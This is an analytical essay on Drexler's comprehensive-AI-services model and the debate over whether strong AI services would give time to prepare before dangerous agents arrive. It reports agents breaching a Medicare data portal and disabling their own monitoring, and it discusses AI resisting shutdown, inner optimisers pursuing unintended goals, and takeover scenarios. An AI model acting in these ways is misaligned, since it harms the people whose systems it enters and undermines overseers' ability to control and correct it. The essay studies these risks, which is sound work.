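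In July 2023 Drexler wrote that this "has happened", because language models can predict that people would object to an AI system that turns the world into paperclips or makes them happy through forced brain surgery. He was right that machine learning could produce such models. Using one as a safeguard is harder, because a planner that searches through enough possibilities can find bad plans that the model approves. A model that approves one bad plan in a thousand will almost certainly stop any particular bad plan, but if a planner generates 10,000 of them, about ten will pass.

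### Goals that training did not intend

A system trained on a bounded task can learn an unbounded goal. For this reason, Shah worried about inner optimisers even in specialised systems. An inner optimiser is a trained system that searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on. For example, a scheduling service trained on one-day episodes might learn the goal of keeping a factory's machines running. It would score well every day, even if that goal extended past the end of each episode.

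Such a goal would be harder to detect in a system that keeps learning or planning after release, because its behaviour could change after the developers had tested it.

Language models gave AI systems another way to acquire dangerous goals. Drexler observed in 2023 that these models show intelligence without having goals of their own, but can role-play an agent that plans to conquer the world. He thought a model playing such a role in effect becomes such an agent, and he called the development "far from reassuring".

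Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, traced the difference between AI and animals to how each came about. Evolution keeps organisms that survive long enough to reproduce, so survival shapes everything about them. Developers choose a model's parameters for how well they perform a task, not for the model's own survival. He compared AI systems to domestic animals, which people breed to be useful and pleasing. He worried more that AI would please people in ways that damage their judgement and values, as social media feeds already can.

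But the essay lists several ways AI systems might come to pursue goals or preserve themselves. They might imitate the people in their training data or learn such behaviour through reinforcement learning. Developers might design them to have persistent goals, or economic pressure might favour systems that do. Drexler calls this "contingent agency" and thinks developers and governments can control it, because it depends on particular choices.

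This distinction helps with prevention but makes less difference once something has gone wrong. An agent that imitates a character who fears death could resist being switched off just as effectively as one with a built-in drive to survive. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler admits that the essay's title "drops important qualifiers". His qualified claim is that AI systems don't *have* to develop dangerous drives, and developers still have to make sure they don't.

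### What deployed agents have done

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026). In one June incident, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) described agents that treated ordinary instructions as permission to interfere with monitoring.

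These cases show that giving an agent an assignment doesn't by itself keep its behaviour within acceptable limits. An agent may enter a system where it has no right to be just because getting in helps with the job, like the second machine that saves 20 minutes, even if it has no long-term plan for gaining power. The cases can't show how often agents misbehave, since they leave out the tasks that went well. They also don't refute open agency, which relies on restricted access and independent checks as well as bounded assignments. But those safeguards have to work in practice, and OpenAI's controls didn't prevent the Medicare breach.

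There is less direct evidence about catastrophic harm. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of such harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed, and suspected that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Drexler claims that bounded roles can stay safe even when superintelligent-level systems fill them. If METR is right that the models' limited ability was the main protection, the absence of a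 catastrophe by mid-2026 is little evidence for Drexler's claim.

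## Would services come before dangerous agents, and give time to prepare?

If mainly limited ability kept AI agents from causing a catastrophe in mid-2026, a lot depends on what people build before agents become capable enough to cause one. Drexler expected strong AI services to exist before any AGI agent did, and thought they could give people superintelligent-level help. He wanted people to use the interval for "unopposed preparation", making the world hard to take over.

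### Drexler's sequence

In the classic story, an AI system improves itself until it can seize control. Drexler points out that such a system must be good at building AI before it is good at modelling the world, choosing world-changing goals and carrying out a plan to take power. So its developers would have a very strong tool for AI research while it was still fairly harmless, and would know how to use it from training and applying weaker versions. Drexler sees no good reason for them to seal the tool inside one opaque machine and let it run.

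Drexler argues that by the time anyone could build an AGI agent, people "will (or readily could)" have superintelligent-level services. The words in brackets weaken the claim, because people who could readily have these services might not choose to develop them.

Drexler sketches how they might use those services for defence. AI systems would first compete to design attacks and countermeasures, in simulations that favour the attacker. Security services would then deploy the countermeasures that worked, with resources to spare. Surveillance would determine the most that any untrusted group could physically do, and further measures would stop such a group from becoming a threat. As evidence that strong defences are possible, he cites an operating system with mathematically proven security guarantees. He leaves open how rival powers would come to accept such an arrangement.

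The plan depends on how strong agents are relative to the rest of the world. Bostrom had said that an agent has a "superpower", in hacking for example, only if it far exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. An agent that could overwhelm the world of 2019 might therefore have no superpowers in a world full of equally capable services. Drexler concluded that people could live alongside superintelligent agents that didn't share their values. He also hoped that good security would let people treat some AI systems as persons, without having to stunt or enslave them to stay safe.

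All of this requires the defences to be ready before dangerous agents arrive. But Drexler also thought that AGI agents would probably appear "unless actively prevented", and that services would make them easier to build. Services would therefore let preparation start but also shorten the time available for it.

### The planner, the executor and the internet

In the comments under Shah's summary, Dai noted that Drexler had argued only that strong services *can* come first. Dai asked why someone wouldn't assemble an AGI agent from the available services, or hire services to design one, as soon as they could. If someone did, strong services and dangerous agents would arrive almost together.

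Shah first said he expected Drexler to answer that services could already do anything an agent could. Dai replied that the chance to take over the world before anyone had prepared was by itself a strong motive to build an agent. Shah then suggested that a hastily built agent wouldn't be much more capable than the services around it, and so couldn't take over. Dai answered that ordinary police and armies equipped with AI services would then be enough, and Drexler wouldn't have needed a special plan for defending against agents. The plan makes sense only if agents are unusually dangerous and also arrive late.

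Shah gave one reason to expect agents to come late. The methods of 2019 produced systems that optimised over limited periods, and it was unclear how to extend them to very long plans. Dai pointed out that it was just as unclear how to do many other things that comprehensive services would require, including the strategic planning that Drexler described. Shah still had the intuition that agents were harder to build, but wrote that he didn't really know why. He conceded that Drexler's case on this key point wasn't strong enough to convince everyone.

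Shah then listed the parts of the report he thought relevant, and Dai found that most of them showed only that agents wouldn't come *earlier* than services. For example, the claim that the ability to build AI precedes the ability to take over makes it unlikely that a lone superintelligent agent would appear in a world with no other strong AI, but agents could still arrive a week after services. If services would meet most needs, as Drexler claims, ordinary customers have less reason to want an agent, but this wouldn't deter someone who wants power. And if training for one task leaves a component with "no spare time to daydream about world domination", it is unlikely to become an agent by accident, but someone could still connect several components to make one on purpose.

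Two of Drexler's arguments, if correct, imply a real delay between services and dangerous agents. The first is that AGI agents, unlike services, require conceptual breakthroughs. He reports this as a widely held view and does little to defend it. The second is that fitting every ability into one autonomous, self-modifying agent takes extra work. Dai asked why that work would be more than negligible, since someone could connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out and give both access to the internet.

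Shah answered that Drexler wouldn't call the result an AGI agent, because nobody would have trained the whole system to pursue one long-term goal and a person could still read each plan before the system acted on it. Shah admitted that this didn't clearly solve any major problem. Under this definition, Drexler can still say that services would come before AGI agents, but people preparing for danger need to know when a dangerous system will arrive, whether or not it counts as an agent.

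In *Drexler on AI Risk*, Peter McCluskey (2019) saw a possible source of delay in Drexler's remarks about strategy. Senior decision makers would have planning services powerful enough to produce dangerously broad plans, and McCluskey thought they would probably restrict others' access to those services. The public would have weaker services, and combining a self-driving car, a translator, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover didn't sound dangerous to him.

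On this reading, the delay comes from institutions rather than technical difficulty. Fairly responsible organisations would have to develop services well before anyone else had equally powerful AI. McCluskey considered this plausible but one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis. He was about 50% confident that the services model, with ordinary vigilance from developers, would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe.

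Ngo doubted that any such arrangement would last. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, he argued that people would eventually have the technology to build agents with unbounded goals, and that those agents would overtake services because they would be more efficient internally and would work harder at improving themselves. He didn't want to rely on global coordination to stop people from building them, because people are generally bad at it. Drexler could reply that good defences would work even if some group broke the rules. But his defences include surveillance of every untrusted group, which would also take a lot of coordination.

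### Cheap hardware and fast research

McCluskey would have been more confident that responsible organisations would develop powerful AI first if he had been sure that it needed expensive hardware. Drexler estimates that a $150,000 machine from 2017 had more capacity than a human brain, which suggests that powerful AI might not need expensive hardware.

His comparison for speech recognition used Deep Speech 2, a system from the Chinese company Baidu that could transcribe English and Mandarin about as well as people. According to Drexler, it needed about 1 GFLOP/s, or 10⁹ arithmetic operations a second, which is a millionth of the machine's capacity. He supposed that the areas for hearing and language make up 1% of the brain and that transcription needs a tenth of their capacity, or a thousandth of the whole brain's. Dividing a thousandth by a millionth gives his figure of about a thousand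 brains.

Even if his guess about the brain were 1,000 times too high, the machine would still match one brain. Other methods give much lower figures. Drexler calculates that a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom would put the same machine between one brain and a ten-millionth of one, depending on how much biological detail a simulation has to include. Drexler's method seems better suited to this question, because an AI system can do a job without simulating the brain cells that do it in people. The method's main weakness is that it extends results from perception and translation to kinds of thinking that no machine could do at the time.

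If Drexler's estimate is right, once somebody had worked out the software for a dangerous agent, nobody would have to wait for better hardware to run it. Many organisations could afford to run it, perhaps at far more than human speed, so restricting access to a few large services would offer less protection. That would leave less time to prepare. But the estimate is mainly about running a system, and the general models that came later cost so much to train that only a few companies could afford to. That expense gives the leading companies some of the head start McCluskey hoped for, at least until someone steals or publishes a trained model.

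Faster research could also shorten the time to prepare, even if it helps attackers and defenders equally. Suppose a reckless group needs 24 months of research to build a dangerous agent, while defenders need 12 months of research and then 6 months to install their defenses. The defenders finish 6 months ahead. If AI services make all research ten times faster but don't speed up installation, the group needs 2.4 months and the defenders need 7.2, so the agent arrives before the defenses are ready.

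Defenders would do better if they kept the faster research tools to themselves. Drexler thought rapid progress with proprietary tools could put the leading developer far ahead of its competitors. A careful leader could then use part of that lead to work on defence, though competition would give it a reason to use the time for something else.

### The people who would prepare

Drexler expected people to keep making the strategic decisions during this period. Some choices have to be fast, but he argued that people can plan for those in advance. American officials, for example, spent decades planning and revising a nuclear strategy that provides for an almost immediate counterstrike. In an emergency, a leader could look over excellent options from AI advisers and "make a quick, gut choice". Drexler thought handing over more control to AI would bring growing risks and only slight benefits, so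 leaders would keep their authority unless someone forced them out.

Ngo replies that a chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's advice becomes redundant. This argument is stronger for companies than for governments, because a company's owners can replace its chief executive to save money or time, whereas a head of government has more ways to stay in office. But a leader who stays in office may still exercise little judgement. A leader who picks by instinct from options that AI systems wrote depends heavily on which options those systems included.

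Drexler granted that people could also use services to do harm. Criminals and hostile states would have access to them, and so would people who wanted to build agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible. Other services would hurt people without malice, by destroying jobs, invading privacy, or pleasing the people they harm, as addictive games do. He thought AI could help detect and stop bad actors. Still, the preparation would be "unopposed" only in the sense that no AGI agent would yet be working against it, since human opponents could use many of the same services as the defenders.

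Dai complained that the report treats the human side of the problem mostly as a matter of what people choose to do with AI. Well-meaning people also make mistakes, and Dai thought AI would by default make this worse, for instance by changing the world so quickly that people face situations their judgement isn't suited to. Dai preferred to ask how to design systems of people and AI together to minimize the total risk. According to Dai, Drexler had written privately that two problems of this kind were "critically important", but the report gave the subject only three short paragraphs.

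Shah was more hopeful, because developers could build services that point out people's blind spots or warn them when a plan would close off future options. Dai worried that the most important of these services would appear late, since they depend on many simpler ones. He also worried that it would be hard to limit access to the simpler ones in the meantime. Shah agreed with both points. So even if services come before agents, dangerous services may come before the ones that help people use them wisely.

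### What happened by late 2026

By 2026 AI was speeding up AI research but had not taken it over. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 when they included other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their tentative view that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

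This fits Drexler's account of how recursive improvement would begin, with AI tools helping people build better tools. It fits his predicted order less well, because people were already widely using capable agents while research automation was still partial. In October 2026 the broadcaster CNA reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's personal agent (*Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*).

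Companies had therefore done roughly what Dai described. They connected systems that plan to systems that act, gave them access to the internet, and sold the result without waiting for a comprehensive set of services. These products aren't AGI agents in Drexler's strict sense, since they don't redesign themselves, so his prediction could still come true by his definition. But turning a strong general model into an agent evidently takes little extra work. If a future model is capable enough to be dangerous as an agent, there is no reason to expect a long wait before someone uses it as one. The time left to prepare is the interval between agents that cause limited harm and agents that could cause a catastrophe.

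People also have to notice where they are in that interval. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

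The best example of preparation so far comes from cryptography. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government. Both companies now plan to replace their own cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that neither will publish its methods, much as McCluskey expected responsible organisations to keep dangerous knowledge to themselves.

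Defenders had two advantages that they may not have next time. The companies that made the discovery wanted to help them, and the United States had already adopted replacement standards designed to resist quantum computers. Even so, the two companies need months to change their own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI also warned that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing this research, so nobody knows how long defenders have before someone less careful finds the same weaknesses.

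Ordinary software flaws are a less encouraging case. In November 2026, the Infosecurity Magazine article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* described a review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The reviewers counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. AI had made the search much faster, but maintainers still had to check each report, repair the code and get users to install the new version.

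Attackers haven't exploited most of these flaws. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, published by Clubic in November, put the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit at about 1.4%, close to its earlier level. But because the number of recorded flaws has more than doubled, a steady share means that attackers exploit more than twice as many.
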